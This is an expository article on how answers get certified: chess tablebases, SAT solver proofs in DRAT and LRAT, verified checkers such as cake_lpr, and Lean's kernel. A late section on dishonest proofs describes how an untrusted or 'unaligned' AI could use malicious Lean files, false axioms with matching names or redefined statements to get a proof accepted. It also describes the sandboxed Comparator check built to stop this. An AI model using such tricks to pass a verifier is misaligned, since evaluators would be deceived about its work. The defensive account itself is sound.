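This result does not apply directly to ordinary chess, because an 8 × 8 board has a fixed number of positions and a large enough computer could in principle store the outcome of each. Nor does the number of possible moves rule out short certificates. Fraenkel later made this point with nim. Players take turns to remove any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Moderately sized games of nim have more possible moves than chess, yet a simple rule gives the winner. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above the other, and every column has an even number of 1s, as with heaps of 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110), the player to move loses. Any move from such a position breaks the pattern, and the opponent can always restore it. This short argument proves who wins without listing every possible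 reply. Perhaps some chess positions have similarly short proofs, but nobody has found a general method for writing them.

### What a chess engine calculates instead

An engine avoids the full list of replies by stopping its search early and estimating the value of the positions it has reached. Suppose White has two moves. The engine estimates the positions after Black's replies to the first move at +0.5 and +1.8 pawns, and those after Black's replies to the second at −0.3 and +4.0. Black will choose whichever reply is worse for White, so the engine scores the moves at +0.5 and −0.3 and reports the higher score, +0.5. Real searches go much deeper but combine estimates in a similar way.

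With about 30 legal moves in each position, looking even ten moves ahead for each side would give 30²⁰, or about 3 × 10²⁹, lines. Engines can skip replies that cannot affect the result, which in the best case cuts the total to about its square root, 6 × 10¹⁴. To look further ahead, they also skip lines that look unpromising or search them less deeply, so they may miss the best defence.

Older engines compute these estimates with a handwritten formula that adds up the values of the pieces and adjusts for features such as an exposed king. Newer engines mostly use a neural network trained to predict the results of games or the scores from deeper searches. Either kind may be accurate on average, but neither gives a limit on the error for a particular position. The reported +0.5 in the example depends on a single estimate, so it is badly wrong if the estimated position is in fact lost for White.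 Some engines convert their scores into chances of winning, but these describe how often players won similar positions in past games, not the result of perfect play.

A report such as "mate in eight" is closer to a proof, because the search found a checkmate at the end of the lines it examined. The engine usually displays only one of those lines, but a researcher could ask it for White's reply to every possible defence and have a simple program check the list. If the list is small enough, this turns the verdict into a certificate.

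### Tablebases and solved games

For chess positions with few pieces, programs can compute exact outcomes. The program lists every position with a given set of pieces and marks the checkmates. It then works backwards, marking the positions from which one side can force checkmate in one move, then in two, and so on. Positions that are still unmarked at the end are draws. A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the program looks up the outcome in a smaller table it has already computed. Chess programmers have completed these tables, called tablebases, for up to seven pieces, including the kings.

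By 2003, Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues had built a database of 13 trillion checkers positions, compressed into 148 gigabytes. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team announced that it had solved the game and that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The team had searched forward from the opening until its lines of play reached positions in the databases. It did not compute the outcome of all of the roughly 5 × 10²⁰ positions in the game.

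Tablebase results are exact, but they don't come with short certificates. A user can check an entry by comparing it with the entries for the positions one move later. For instance, if White can win in five moves, some move must lead to a position in which every reply by Black allows a win in at most four. If every entry passes this test, the table is correct, provided the program generates legal moves correctly. The table is therefore its own certificate, but checking all of it takes roughly as much work as computing it. In practice, people check tablebases by recomputing them.

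*Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* (Hurd and Haworth, 2010) collects errors found in endgame databases and the programs that use them. The generator in the chess program FEG failed to record that a player was already checkmated in some endgames where the longest forced mate takes one move. The error affected seven four-piece tables and 35 five-piece tables, then spread to many six-piece tables before Marc Bourzutschky, who was computing them, noticed it. In checkers, Schaeffer compared his databases with those of an independent team and found errors in both. He also found faults in processors, memory and disks. At the 2002 World Computer-Checkers Championship, the program KingsRow lost a drawn game because it read a correct database incorrectly.

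The most widely used chess tables at the time, by Eugene Nalimov, came with a separate test of each table. The test had caught some faulty tables, but it shared 80% of its code with the program that generated them, so the same mistake could have affected both programs. Hurd and Haworth report that nobody had found an error in the published tables. That is much stronger evidence than anyone has for an engine's verdict in a crowded middlegame, but relying on the tables still means trusting the generator and the computers that ran it.

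Hurd also built tables with a smaller trusted base. He wrote the rules of chess, apart from pawns and castling, as about 60 definitions in HOL4, a program that checks formal proofs. Proving each entry separately was infeasible, so he represented all positions with the same distance to mate as one compressed set, and proved each set correct from the one before. The method covered only endings with four pieces and no pawns, because the sets become hard to compress. Its results agreed with Nalimov's tables.

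### Labels that are reliable in only one direction

In mathematics, a proof that Lean accepts shows that a statement follows from Lean's axioms, but a failed search for a proof doesn't show that the statement is false. The proof may be too long for the program to find, or it may not exist. Gödel proved that any consistent system that is strong enough for arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can recognise, leaves some statements neither provable nor disprovable. Cook and Reckhow note that the problem of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is in NP. Even a certified "no" would rule out only proofs up to that length.

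If a researcher labels every unproved statement "false", the wrong labels fall on the true statements that are hardest to prove. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 statements are true and a prover finds proofs of 300. Labeling the other 700 "false" mislabels the 200 true statements that were too hard for the prover, an error rate of 20%. A model that judged only the 300 proved statements to be true would score 100%. The safe method is to search for proofs of both the statement and its negation, and to leave the item out if both searches fail.

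A computer program that fails a correct test contains an error, but one that passes may still fail on inputs nobody tried. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) examined solutions by the language model Qwen3-4B that passed the public tests, and found that 21% were wrong on one set of programming problems and 65% on another. On logic puzzles, where the checker confirmed only some of the requirements for a correct answer, 73% of the accepted answers were wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore trained models to avoid the rejected answers, without rewarding the accepted ones.

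Each kind of check also gives an evaluator a bound. If a model has to submit Lean proofs, the share that Lean accepts is a lower bound on the share of the statements it could prove, because it may have a sound argument that it failed to write in Lean. If the model has to submit programs, the share that passes the tests is an upper bound on the share that is correct.

### Interactive proofs

A checker can sometimes confirm an answer that has no known short certificate, if it can put questions to the program that found the answer and choose those questions at random. Theorists call this an interactive proof and the answering program the prover. Its simplest form can show that a formula is unsatisfiable. Take

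(a or b) and (not a) and (not b)

Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace "not a" by 1 − a, "a or b" by a + b − ab, and "and" by multiplication. The formula becomes

P(a, b) = (a + b − ab)(1 − a)(1 − b)

P is 1 for an assignment that satisfies the formula and 0 for any other, so summing P over the four assignments counts the satisfying ones. The prover claims that this sum is 0, and the exchange then runs as follows.

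1. The prover sends g(a) = a − a², which it claims is P(a, 0) + P(a, 1). The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 0. It then picks a random number, say 7, and computes g(7) = −42.
2. The prover sends h(b) = −42 + 78b − 36b², which it claims is P(7, b). The checker confirms that h(0) + h(1) = −42, picks another random number, say 5, and computes h(5) = −552.
3. The checker puts a = 7 and b = 5 into P itself, gets −552, and accepts.

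If the total were not 0, the prover would have to send a wrong polynomial to pass the opening check. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a random number would almost certainly expose the difference or force the prover to send another wrong polynomial in the next round. If the number is chosen from a range of a million, a wrong polynomial of degree 2 matches the correct one at that number with a probability of at most two in a million in each round. Real versions calculate with remainders after division by a large prime to keep the numbers manageable. A formula with n variables takes n rounds, and the checker never goes through the 2ⁿ assignments.

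Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that every question a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof. This class, PSPACE, includes NP, coNP, and generalized chess with a polynomial limit on game length. Other theorists later found protocols for generalized chess without that limit, using two provers that must not be able to communicate with each other.

This method has limits as a source of labels. The prover must not know the random numbers in advance, or it could construct wrong polynomials that pass. It must also compute the correct polynomials, which for an unstructured formula means summing over all the assignments. This is infeasible for a few hundred variables, even when a SAT solver would find a short proof. The checker may still accept a false claim, but it can make the chance negligible by choosing its random numbers from a larger range.

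A saved record of the exchange also convinces only people who trust that the numbers were random. The publisher of a test could instead compute the numbers from the prover's messages with a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably. Anyone could then repeat the check, but they would have to assume that no prover can search for messages that give favourable numbers.

With similar methods, a developer could prove that a particular engine reports +1.8 for a position. Others would then not have to trust the computer that ran the engine, but the estimate could still be wrong about who wins.

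## How a SAT solver proves that no solution exists

A SAT solver guesses values for a few variables and works out what follows, rather than trying assignments one by one. Whenever a guess leads to a contradiction, the solver adds a condition to the formula, ruling out the combination of values that caused it. A proof of unsatisfiability is mostly the list of these conditions in the order the solver added them.

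### Guessing, propagating and learning

A solver reads a formula as a list of clauses. Each clause consists of literals, which are variables or their negations. An assignment satisfies the formula if every clause contains at least one true literal. If all but one of a clause's literals are false and the last is unassigned, the clause is called a unit clause, and its last literal must be true. Setting that literal to true may create more unit clauses, which force more literals. Unit propagation repeats this step until no unit clause remains or until some clause has only false literals, which is called a conflict.

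Suppose a formula contains these clauses among many others:

(not q or r), (not q or not r or s), (not r or not s)

The solver has guessed that p is true and now guesses that q is true. The clause on the left forces r to be true, and the middle clause then forces s to be true. This makes every literal in (not r or not s) false. To find the cause, the solver works backwards with resolution, the same rule as in the pigeonhole proofs. It resolves the violated clause with the clause that forced s, which gives (not q or not r), and then with the clause that forced r, which gives (not q). It adds (not q) to the formula, takes back its guess and continues.

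The learned clause doesn't mention p, so q must be false whatever p is, and the solver won't repeat the same conflict after changing p. Most modern solvers use this method, called conflict-driven clause learning. The solver stops when its assignment satisfies every clause, or when it learns the empty clause. The empty clause has no literals, so no assignment can make it true.

### What a DRAT proof contains

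A checker can test a learned clause without a record of the solver's guesses. It sets every literal of the clause to false and runs unit propagation. If this ends in a conflict, no assignment can satisfy the formula and make the clause false, so adding the clause removes no solutions. This test is called reverse unit propagation. For the clause (not q), the checker sets q to true and reaches the same conflict as the solver.

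Some useful clauses fail this test because they don't follow from the formula. An example is the abbreviation, on which the short proofs of the pigeonhole formulas depend. To introduce a new variable z that stands for "a and b", a solver adds three clauses:

(not z or a), (not z or b), (z or not a or not b)

The original formula doesn't mention z, so it doesn't imply any of the clauses that define z. A more permissive rule, RAT, allows them. The solver names one literal l of the new clause C as the pivot. For every clause D that contains "not l", the checker combines C with the rest of D and tests the result by reverse unit propagation. If all the combinations pass, the checker adds C.

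Adding C is safe because any assignment that satisfies the formula but makes C false can be repaired by changing the pivot l to true. This makes C true and can only make clauses containing "not l" false. For each such clause D, the combination of C and the rest of D follows from the formula, so the original assignment already made one of its literals true. Every literal in C was false, so the true literal is in the rest of D and keeps D true. A RAT step can therefore remove some solutions but never all of them.

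In the example, the clauses with pivot "not z" pass immediately, because no clause contains z yet. The last clause has pivot z. Combining it with (not z or a) gives (z or not a or not b or a), which is always true because it contains both a and "not a". Combining it with (not z or b) also gives a clause that is always true, because it contains both b and "not b".

*CaDiCaL 3.0* (Pollitt, Fleury and colleagues, 2026) describes a solver that uses such steps to rewrite formulas with fewer clauses. For example, a formula that contains (aᵢ or bⱼ) for every pairing of ten a's with ten b's needs 100 clauses to do so. By adding a new variable z, the solver can replace them with 20 clauses, ten of the form (aᵢ or z) and ten of the form (bⱼ or not z).

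A proof can also delete clauses. Solvers learn so many that keeping them all would slow propagation, so they discard those that seem useless, and the proof records the deletions so that the checker can discard the same clauses. Deletions need no evidence, because removing a clause can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. At worst, a later step needs the missing clause and the checker rejects the proof. But a deletion can also make a later RAT step valid, since the checker then has fewer clauses to combine with the new one. The solver and the checker must therefore treat the same clauses as deleted, and tools have differed on this.

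Together, these rules make up DRAT, short for "deletion resolution asymmetric tautology". An asymmetric tautology is a clause that passes reverse unit propagation.

### A proof to check by hand

Here is a formula with two variables and no solution. Solvers read it in the DIMACS format, which numbers the variables (x is 1 and y is 2), uses a minus sign for "not" and ends each clause with a 0.

| Number | Clause | DIMACS |
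|---|---|---|
| 1 | (x or y) | 1 2 0 |
| 2 | (x or not y) | 1 -2 0 |
| 3 | (not x or y) | -1 2 0 |
| 4 | (not x or not y) | -1 -2 0 |

If the solver guesses that x is false, clause 1 forces y to be true, which violates clause 2. The solver therefore learns the clause (x), which forces x to be true. Clause 3 then forces y to be true, which violates clause 4. This conflict doesn't depend on a guess, so the solver derives the empty clause. The DRAT proof has two lines, "1 0" for (x) and "0" for the empty clause.

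LRAT, a more detailed format, numbers the added clauses and lists the clauses that justify each one:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The upper line adds clause 5. After the number comes the clause itself, "1", meaning (x), and a 0 that ends it. Then come the hints, "1 2", and another 0. To check the line, assume that x is false:

- Hint 1 points to (x or y). Since x is false, y must be true.
- Hint 2 points to (x or not y). Both literals are false, which is a conflict, so the checker accepts (x).

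The lower line adds clause 6, which has no literals between its number and the 0, so it is the empty clause. There is nothing to assume:

- Hint 5 points to (x), so x must be true.
- Hint 3 points to (not x or y), so y must be true.
- Hint 4 points to (not x or not y). Both literals are false, so the checker accepts the empty clause, and the formula is unsatisfiable.

The proof needs clause 5. None of the four original clauses is a unit clause, so propagation for the empty clause could not start from them alone. The order of the hints also matters. With the hints "3 4 5", the checker would start with (not x or y), find two undecided literals and reject the line, even though the formula is unsatisfiable. Without clause 4, the formula would have a solution (x and y both true), and no choice of hints would produce a conflict.

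An unsatisfiable formula usually has many proofs. For the same four clauses, Pollitt and colleagues give one that derives (not x), then (y), then the empty clause. This proof is one step longer but works equally well as a label.

### How hints replace search

A DRAT checker has to find the unit clauses itself. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, by Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, points out that checking one added clause may involve thousands of unit clauses. Scanning the whole formula for each would be very slow. Fast checkers avoid most of the scanning by using the same kind of index as solvers, but checking often remains slow, and the index makes the checker more complicated.

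LRAT was designed to remove this search. For each hint, the checker looks up the clause and crosses out the literals that are already false. If no literal is left, it has found the conflict and accepts the step. If one is left, it sets that literal to true and moves to the next hint. If two or more are left, it rejects the proof.

RAT steps take more work to check. Their hints use a minus sign to mark each clause that contains the opposite of the pivot, but the checker must still go through the whole formula to make sure none is missing. In the worst case, the work grows with the square of the proof's length. Tan, Heule and Myreen report in *Verified LRAT and LPR Proof Checking with cake_lpr* that simple steps dominate most proofs from past competitions, and that users can therefore expect checking time to grow roughly in line with the proof's length.

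In *Efficient, Verified Checking of Propositional Proofs*, Heule, Hunt and colleagues report that their early verified checker took about a week on a proof that the unverified program DRAT-trim checked in about 1.5 seconds. A later verified checker that used LRAT hints took less than three seconds. The early checker was also slow because it ignored deletions and stored its data in slow lists. On another proof, of 5.6 gigabytes, two checkers that both used hints took 89 minutes and just over four minutes, and the faster one had better data structures and read the file more efficiently.

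### From the solver to a verified checker

The usual way to certify a "no" has three steps:

1. The solver writes a DRAT proof.
2. DRAT-trim checks it, searches for the hints and writes an LRAT proof.
3. A formally verified checker tests the LRAT proof against the original formula.

Users don't have to trust the solver or DRAT-trim. If DRAT-trim supplies a wrong hint, the verified checker rejects the step. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues note that DRAT-trim might even turn an incorrect proof into a valid one. This is harmless because the label depends only on the proof that the verified checker accepts.

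The middle step also follows the dependencies backwards from the empty clause and removes any proof steps that aren't needed. *Faster LRAT Checking than Solving with CaDiCaL* (Pollitt, Fleury and Biere, 2023) describes a similar tool for LRAT. It often made proofs two to three times smaller, and in some Sudoku problems 99% of the proof was unnecessary.

Verifying the last checker means proving, with a proof assistant such as Coq or ACL2, that it accepts a proof only if the formula is unsatisfiable. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues did this in both systems. Such a proof may cover the checker's algorithm but not the software that turns it into a running program, so a compiler bug could still make the program accept a bad proof.

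The checker cake_lpr closes that gap. Its developers proved that the rules for adding clauses never turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one, that a simple program follows those rules, and that a faster version does too. They then compiled the faster version with CakeML's verified compiler, so the final theorem is about the machine code. Tan and colleagues explain that the theorem assumes a computer that behaves like the formal model. On such a computer, the program ends without crashing, though it may run out of memory, and if it prints "s VERIFIED UNSAT", the file that the user named contains a formula with no satisfying assignment.

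cake_lpr accepts both LRAT and a more powerful format, LPR, in which the pigeonhole formulas have short proofs that need no new variables. LPR proofs could provide labels for formulas that ordinary solvers fail to solve, if a solver can find the proofs.

### What certification costs

The time needed to write and check a certificate affects coverage, because a researcher with a fixed amount of computing time loses a label whenever the solver finishes but the checker doesn't. In 2023, Pollitt and colleagues extended the solver CaDiCaL to write LRAT directly, without DRAT-trim. On unsatisfiable problems from the 2022 SAT Competition, writing LRAT instead of DRAT slowed the solver by 5%. Solving, writing and checking together took 1.3 times as long as solving alone when the proof was in LRAT, and 2.8 times as long when it was in DRAT.

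A newer checker, verified in the proof assistant Isabelle, reads the proof while the solver is still writing it, so nobody has to store the file. In a test on 2022 competition problems, it confirmed all 151 answers, and solving and checking together took 10% longer than solving alone. When cake_lpr ran in the same way, it failed to confirm 13 of the answers, in several cases because it ran out of memory. However, the newer checker's proof of correctness covers only its code in an intermediate language, so users still have to trust the compiler that produces the machine code.

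The 2026 paper on CaDiCaL 3.0 has more recent figures. Pollitt and colleagues ran several solvers on the 400 problems of the 2025 competition, with a limit of 5,000 seconds, and counted how many they showed to be unsatisfiable:

| Solver | Proof format | Solved without proof | Solved and checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL 3.0 | LRAT | 170 | 166 |
| CaDiCaL 2.0 | LRAT | 153 | 152 |
| Kissat, 2024 winner | DRAT | 168 | 146 |
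| AE Kissat MAB, 2025 winner | DRAT | 164 | 138 |

The right-hand column counts only the answers that a fast, unverified checker also finished checking in time. Replacing that checker with cake_lpr did not change the figures for CaDiCaL 3.0 and the 2024 Kissat. A researcher who accepts only certified answers therefore loses about 2% of CaDiCaL 3.0's "no" answers and 13% of Kissat's. Checking a DRAT proof can take more than 100 times as long as solving, so some formulas go unlabeled because of the proof format, even if the solver finished quickly.

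Solvers that run on thousands of processors share learned clauses, which makes their proofs harder to assemble. *A Natively Parallel Proof Framework for Clause-Sharing SAT Solving* (Götz, Dörr and Schreiber, 2026) has each solver write its own proof file and mark every clause it took from another solver. Parallel checkers accept those clauses provisionally, then confirm that the other file proves them. A clause may depend only on clauses with lower numbers, so clauses in different files can't depend on each other in a circle.

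Götz and colleagues used 3,072 processor cores to produce a two-terabyte proof for a formula with only 273 variables. Solving took 258 seconds and checking the proof took 127. They have not yet formally verified the checkers.

Another approach checks each step during the parallel run and keeps no proof. SAtRes' *TACAS'26* (2026) announces an extension of this approach to solvers that answer a series of related questions. The drawback for labels is that an outsider who doubts the answer has no proof file to check and must either repeat the whole computation or trust whoever ran it.

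According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, solvers in the 2026 main track get 5,000 seconds and 32 gigabytes of memory, and must certify both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers. Entrants choose among several proof checkers. One wrong answer or wrong certificate disqualifies a solver, according to SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*.

Solvers in the parallel track have to supply an assignment for a "yes", but they don't have to supply a proof for a "no". So a researcher who used competition results as labels would have a proof for a "no" from the main track, but only the solver's verdict for a "no" from the parallel track.

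### Proofs too long to read

According to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT*, a few competition runs in 2014 produced proofs of more than 100 gigabytes, the limit of local storage. Mathematicians have since settled open questions with much larger proofs.

In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. It asks whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. They used one variable for each number, true if the number is red, and two clauses for each triple. For 3, 4 and 5 the clauses are (x₃ or x₄ or x₅) and (not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅), which forbid three blues and three reds respectively.

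A colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, and anyone can check it by going through the triples. No colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,825, and the DRAT proof of this takes up almost 200 terabytes. Reading it at 3,000 characters a minute, without a break, would take more than 120,000 years. The three researchers checked the proof by computer and published a 68-gigabyte file from which others can rebuild the proof. Another group later confirmed the result with a checker verified in Coq.

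Heule's 2018 solution of Schur number five needed a proof about ten times as large. Schur number five is the largest n for which one can colour the numbers 1 to n with five colours so that no a + b = c has all its numbers in one colour (a and b may be equal). With two colours, the largest n is 4, and propagation proves it. If 1 is red, 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4. Then 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. The number 5 cannot be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5.

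With five colours, the answer is 160. The proof that no colouring reaches 161 takes up two petabytes, and Heule confirmed it with a formally verified checker.

Both computations divided the problem into a huge number of cases that computers could solve and check separately. A further proof showed that the cases covered every possibility. Nobody can follow the reasoning of such a proof from start to finish. But McConnell and colleagues ask only that users understand why an accepted certificate proves the answer, and the rules that make it a proof are the same as for the two-variable formula.

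### What a verified check still depends on

The theorem about cake_lpr covers only the formula in the file, not whether that formula expresses the original question. If a researcher gives the checker one version of a formula and the AI model another, perhaps because a script renumbered the variables incorrectly, the certificate is valid but the label may be wrong.

The checker must also read the file correctly. The developers of cake_lpr proved that if the program writes out a formula and reads it back, it gets the same formula. The proof doesn't determine how the program should read irregular files that it would never write. In 2023 experiments, Pollitt and colleagues found that cake_lpr refused some competition files because of empty lines at the end, which is the safe way to fail. The newer Isabelle checker has a formal definition of the file format, and its proof of correctness covers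 the reading step. Users of cake_lpr can have it print the formula it read and compare that with the original.

Hardware faults matter most when they affect the formula or the running checker. During the same experiments, one machine in the cluster produced corrupted proof files, and the checker reported an error. A damaged proof will usually fail, and if every step passes, it is still a valid proof. A memory fault that changed the checker's own data could make it accept a bad step, but the same fault would be unlikely to recur on a different computer.

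Finally, users rely on the proof assistant used to verify the checker. For cake_lpr this is HOL4, and CakeML's stated trusted base includes HOL4's logic, its core program and the computer it runs on. Researchers can reduce this dependence by also running the same LRAT proof through checkers verified in Coq and ACL2. Every checker would then have to accept a false "unsatisfiable" result for it to go unnoticed, most plausibly because of a shared mistake, such as the wrong formula in the input file.

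## How Lean checks a mathematical proof

A SAT certificate can only settle a question that can be written as a finite formula. Many mathematical statements cover infinitely many cases, and a proof assistant such as Lean can certify such statements. In Lean, a program called the kernel accepts or rejects each finished proof.

### From text to kernel

Take the statement that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. Lean defines addition by recursion on the right-hand number: n + 0 is n, and n + (m + 1) is (n + m) + 1. So n + 0 = n holds by definition, but 0 + n = n needs a proof by induction. A person or an AI model could write it like this:

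```
theorem zero_add (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => exact congrArg Nat.succ ih
```

The top line gives the statement, with `Nat` for the natural numbers. The lines after `by` are tactics, which are instructions for building a proof. The tactic `induction` splits the proof into two cases. For n = 0, `rfl` computes both sides and checks that they are equal. For n = k + 1, the proof adds one to both sides of `ih`, the assumption that 0 + k = k.

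The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* divides what happens next into stages. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree, macros expand shorthand, and the elaborator translates the result into Lean's much simpler core language. The elaborator works out, for instance, that this `+` means addition of natural numbers. It also runs the tactics, which here build roughly this term:

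```
fun n => Nat.rec (motive := fun k => 0 + k = k)
  rfl (fun k ih => congrArg Nat.succ ih) n
```

In the core language, a statement is a type and a proof is a term of that type. Just as 5 has the type `Nat`, a correct proof here has the type "for all n, 0 + n = n". The kernel checks a proof by working out the term's type and comparing it with the statement. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a minimal version of the core language with six kinds of expression: variables, universes (types whose members are types), named constants, functions, applications of functions, and "for all" types.

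In the example, `Nat.rec` is the induction rule that Lean derives from the definition of the natural numbers, and the `motive` is the property to prove. The rule requires:

- A proof of 0 + 0 = 0. The term `rfl` proves any statement of the form x = x, and 0 + 0 computes to 0, so the kernel accepts it.
- A function that turns any proof of 0 + k = k into a proof of 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1. The function in the term returns a proof of (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1. By the definition of addition, 0 + (k + 1) computes to (0 + k) + 1, so the kernel accepts this too.

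The complete term is much longer, because it spells out everything the text leaves implicit. In the forum discussion *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026), James Hanson gives the example of the rule n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1. Its proof is a single `rfl`, but the file that separate checkers read has 572 lines, because it puts every part of every expression on its own line and includes the definitions that the theorem depends on.

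### Why nobody has to trust the prover

Suppose a faulty tactic or an AI model produced `fun k ih => ih` for the induction step. That function returns a proof of 0 + k = k, but the rule requires a proof of 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1. The kernel would find that the two statements differ and reject the theorem. According to the Lean Language Reference, bugs in tactics do not threaten Lean's soundness, because every tactic has to produce a term that the kernel checks. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online book, calls this property the de Bruijn criterion. An AI model that writes tactics or core terms does not have to be trusted, just as a SAT solver that writes a DRAT proof does not, because a separate program checks the output.

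The elaborator translates the statement as well as the proof. A mistake in translating the proof only causes a rejection, but the kernel can't detect a mistranslated statement. For example, if a file changes the notation so that `0 + n` is shorthand for `n`, the kernel receives the statement `n = n` and correctly accepts a proof of it, although the text on the screen still shows `0 + n = n`.

### Axioms, "sorry" and compiled evaluation

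The kernel accepts axioms without proof, so an accepted theorem is only as good as the axioms behind it. Lean's command `#print axioms` lists them. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, three are standard and harmless:

| Axiom | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `propext` | treating two statements as equal if each implies the other |
| `Classical.choice` | picking an element from any type that has at least one |
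| `Quot.sound` | treating related objects as equal after grouping them together, as with 1/2 and 2/4 |

In earlier work, Carneiro proved that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent when one assumes that certain very large infinite sets exist. The proof doesn't apply directly to Lean 4, which has features it doesn't cover.

A user can also write `sorry` in place of a proof to fill in later. Lean then uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove any statement. The editor warns about a `sorry` in the current theorem but can still show a tick when the gap is in an earlier theorem that the current one relies on. The list of axioms shows the gap in both cases. It also shows any axiom the author added, even a false one such as `0 = 1`.

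Some proofs rest on computation. To prove that 1,000,003 is prime, a user can write a program that tests for primality, prove that the program is correct, and then run it. The kernel can run the program, but slowly. The tactic `decide +native` compiles the program, runs it at full speed, and adds an axiom stating that the result was "true". The trusted base then includes Lean's compiler and every faster implementation that a library substitutes for a definition, since any difference between the implementation and the definition could make a false statement provable.

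Up to version 4.28, all such proofs listed the same axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since version 4.29, each computation has had its own named axiom. Breitner (2026) announced the change in *Heads up* and noted that users can click on the name to jump to the tactic that added it. Separate axioms make it easier to see what a proof depends on but harder to write a general rule about which axioms to allow. A rule could allow every axiom whose name fits the pattern, but *verify proof*, the documentation for the company Axiom's proof-checking tool, advises against this for untrusted code because an attacker could give a false axiom a matching name.

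A researcher who collects labels can avoid the problem by allowing only the three standard axioms. This reduces coverage, because proofs that need heavy computation may then be too slow to check.

### Judging a proof that may be dishonest

A Lean file can contain programs that run when someone builds it. Such a program could use low-level functions to add a theorem that the kernel never checked, or alter other files on the computer. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. It recommends a tool called Comparator for the riskiest cases, which it says include prize competitions and "unaligned AI".

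The people who run the test write a challenge file that contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. The person or AI model under test supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, a page in Lean's package index, the tool then works as follows:

1. It builds each file in a sandbox that limits what the file's code can change.
2. Also in a sandbox, it exports the resulting definitions and proofs to a plain format. Comparator avoids loading Lean's own compiled files, because an attacker could craft one that corrupts the program reading it.
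3. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the theorem's statement, and every definition used in the statement, is the same in both files. A solution that redefined "prime" to make the theorem easy would fail here.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only axioms on a permitted list.
5. It passes the whole solution through the Lean kernel and, if the user wishes, through a separately written checker called nanoda.

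Comparator compiles its own list of axioms. Jason Rute argued for this in a 2025 forum post, saying that `#print axioms` is user-interface code and may have bugs. The remaining trusted base is the challenge file, Comparator's own code, the sandbox with its operating system and hardware, Lean's logic, and the correctness of at least one of the two checkers.

Comparator's developers built it for the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a series of competitions for AI models. Reservoir's *lean eval* describes a benchmark that also uses Comparator and nanoda and has a fixed challenge file for each problem.

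Questions that ask whether a conjecture is true or false need extra care. A challenge might leave the answer blank and ask for a proof that the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem, is equivalent to that answer. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solution could define the answer to be the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator would accept this, so according to Reservoir, such challenges always need an additional check. A simpler way to get labels is to write two challenges, one for the statement and one for its negation, and accept a proof of either.

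### Other checkers and the Lean Kernel Arena

Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in the programming language Rust, and it reads exported proofs. A forum question by Hanson (2026) shows that the volunteers who maintain Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics for Lean, run nanoda on all of it every day. In the discussion on the Arena, Bailey explained that nanoda can be faster than the official kernel because it does only one task and can use simpler data structures.

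Mario Carneiro's checker lean4lean is written in Lean. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as derived directly from the official C++ kernel and "not really an independent implementation", so the two probably share some bugs. Its main advantage is that Lean can be used to prove things about it. Carneiro hopes to prove the whole checker correct, but by 2024 he had completed only part of the work. He still had to prove, among other things, that all the types of a given term are equal by computation. He had published a proof of this earlier but then found an error in it.

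The Lean Kernel Arena, which Breitner started in January 2026, runs checkers on a common set of exported proofs. In February it had five checkers. The table for the current round has 36 entries, two of them versions of the official kernel, and 277 tests. Of these, 97 are invalid proofs that a checker should reject, 150 are valid proofs that it should accept, and 30 are unusual cases in which either answer is allowed. The table gives these results for the three checkers above, where the time is for checking all of Mathlib:

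| Checker | Invalid proofs rejected (of 97) | Valid proofs accepted (of 150) | Time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, version 4.35 | 97 | 150 | 34 minutes |
| nanoda | 97 | 148 | 16 minutes |
| lean4lean | 97 | 143 | 40 minutes |

Nanoda accepted all but two of the valid proofs and declined to process those two. Lean4lean wrongly rejected seven valid proofs, including a 1.5-gigabyte file. Such failures only reduce coverage. Accepting an invalid proof is more serious, and nine of the 36 entries did so at least once. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean are not among them.

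Some entries are variants of the same program, so there are fewer independent checkers than entries. People have written Lean checkers in languages as varied as Haskell, COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. The fastest entry, nano-lean, checks Mathlib in about a minute and gets every scored test right, though a perfect score only covers mistakes that somebody has written a test for.

### The case for a small kernel

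Leonardo de Moura launched Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft Research. Its goal, according to the Lean Language Reference, is to combine powerful automation with the trust that comes from "a small, independently-implementable logical kernel". The case for trusting proofs written by AI rests on this design, because every proof has to pass the kernel, however capable or deceptive its author is. Because the kernel is small, other people can write their own versions and run the same proof through them. A false theorem then gets through only if its proof exploits a mistake in every version.

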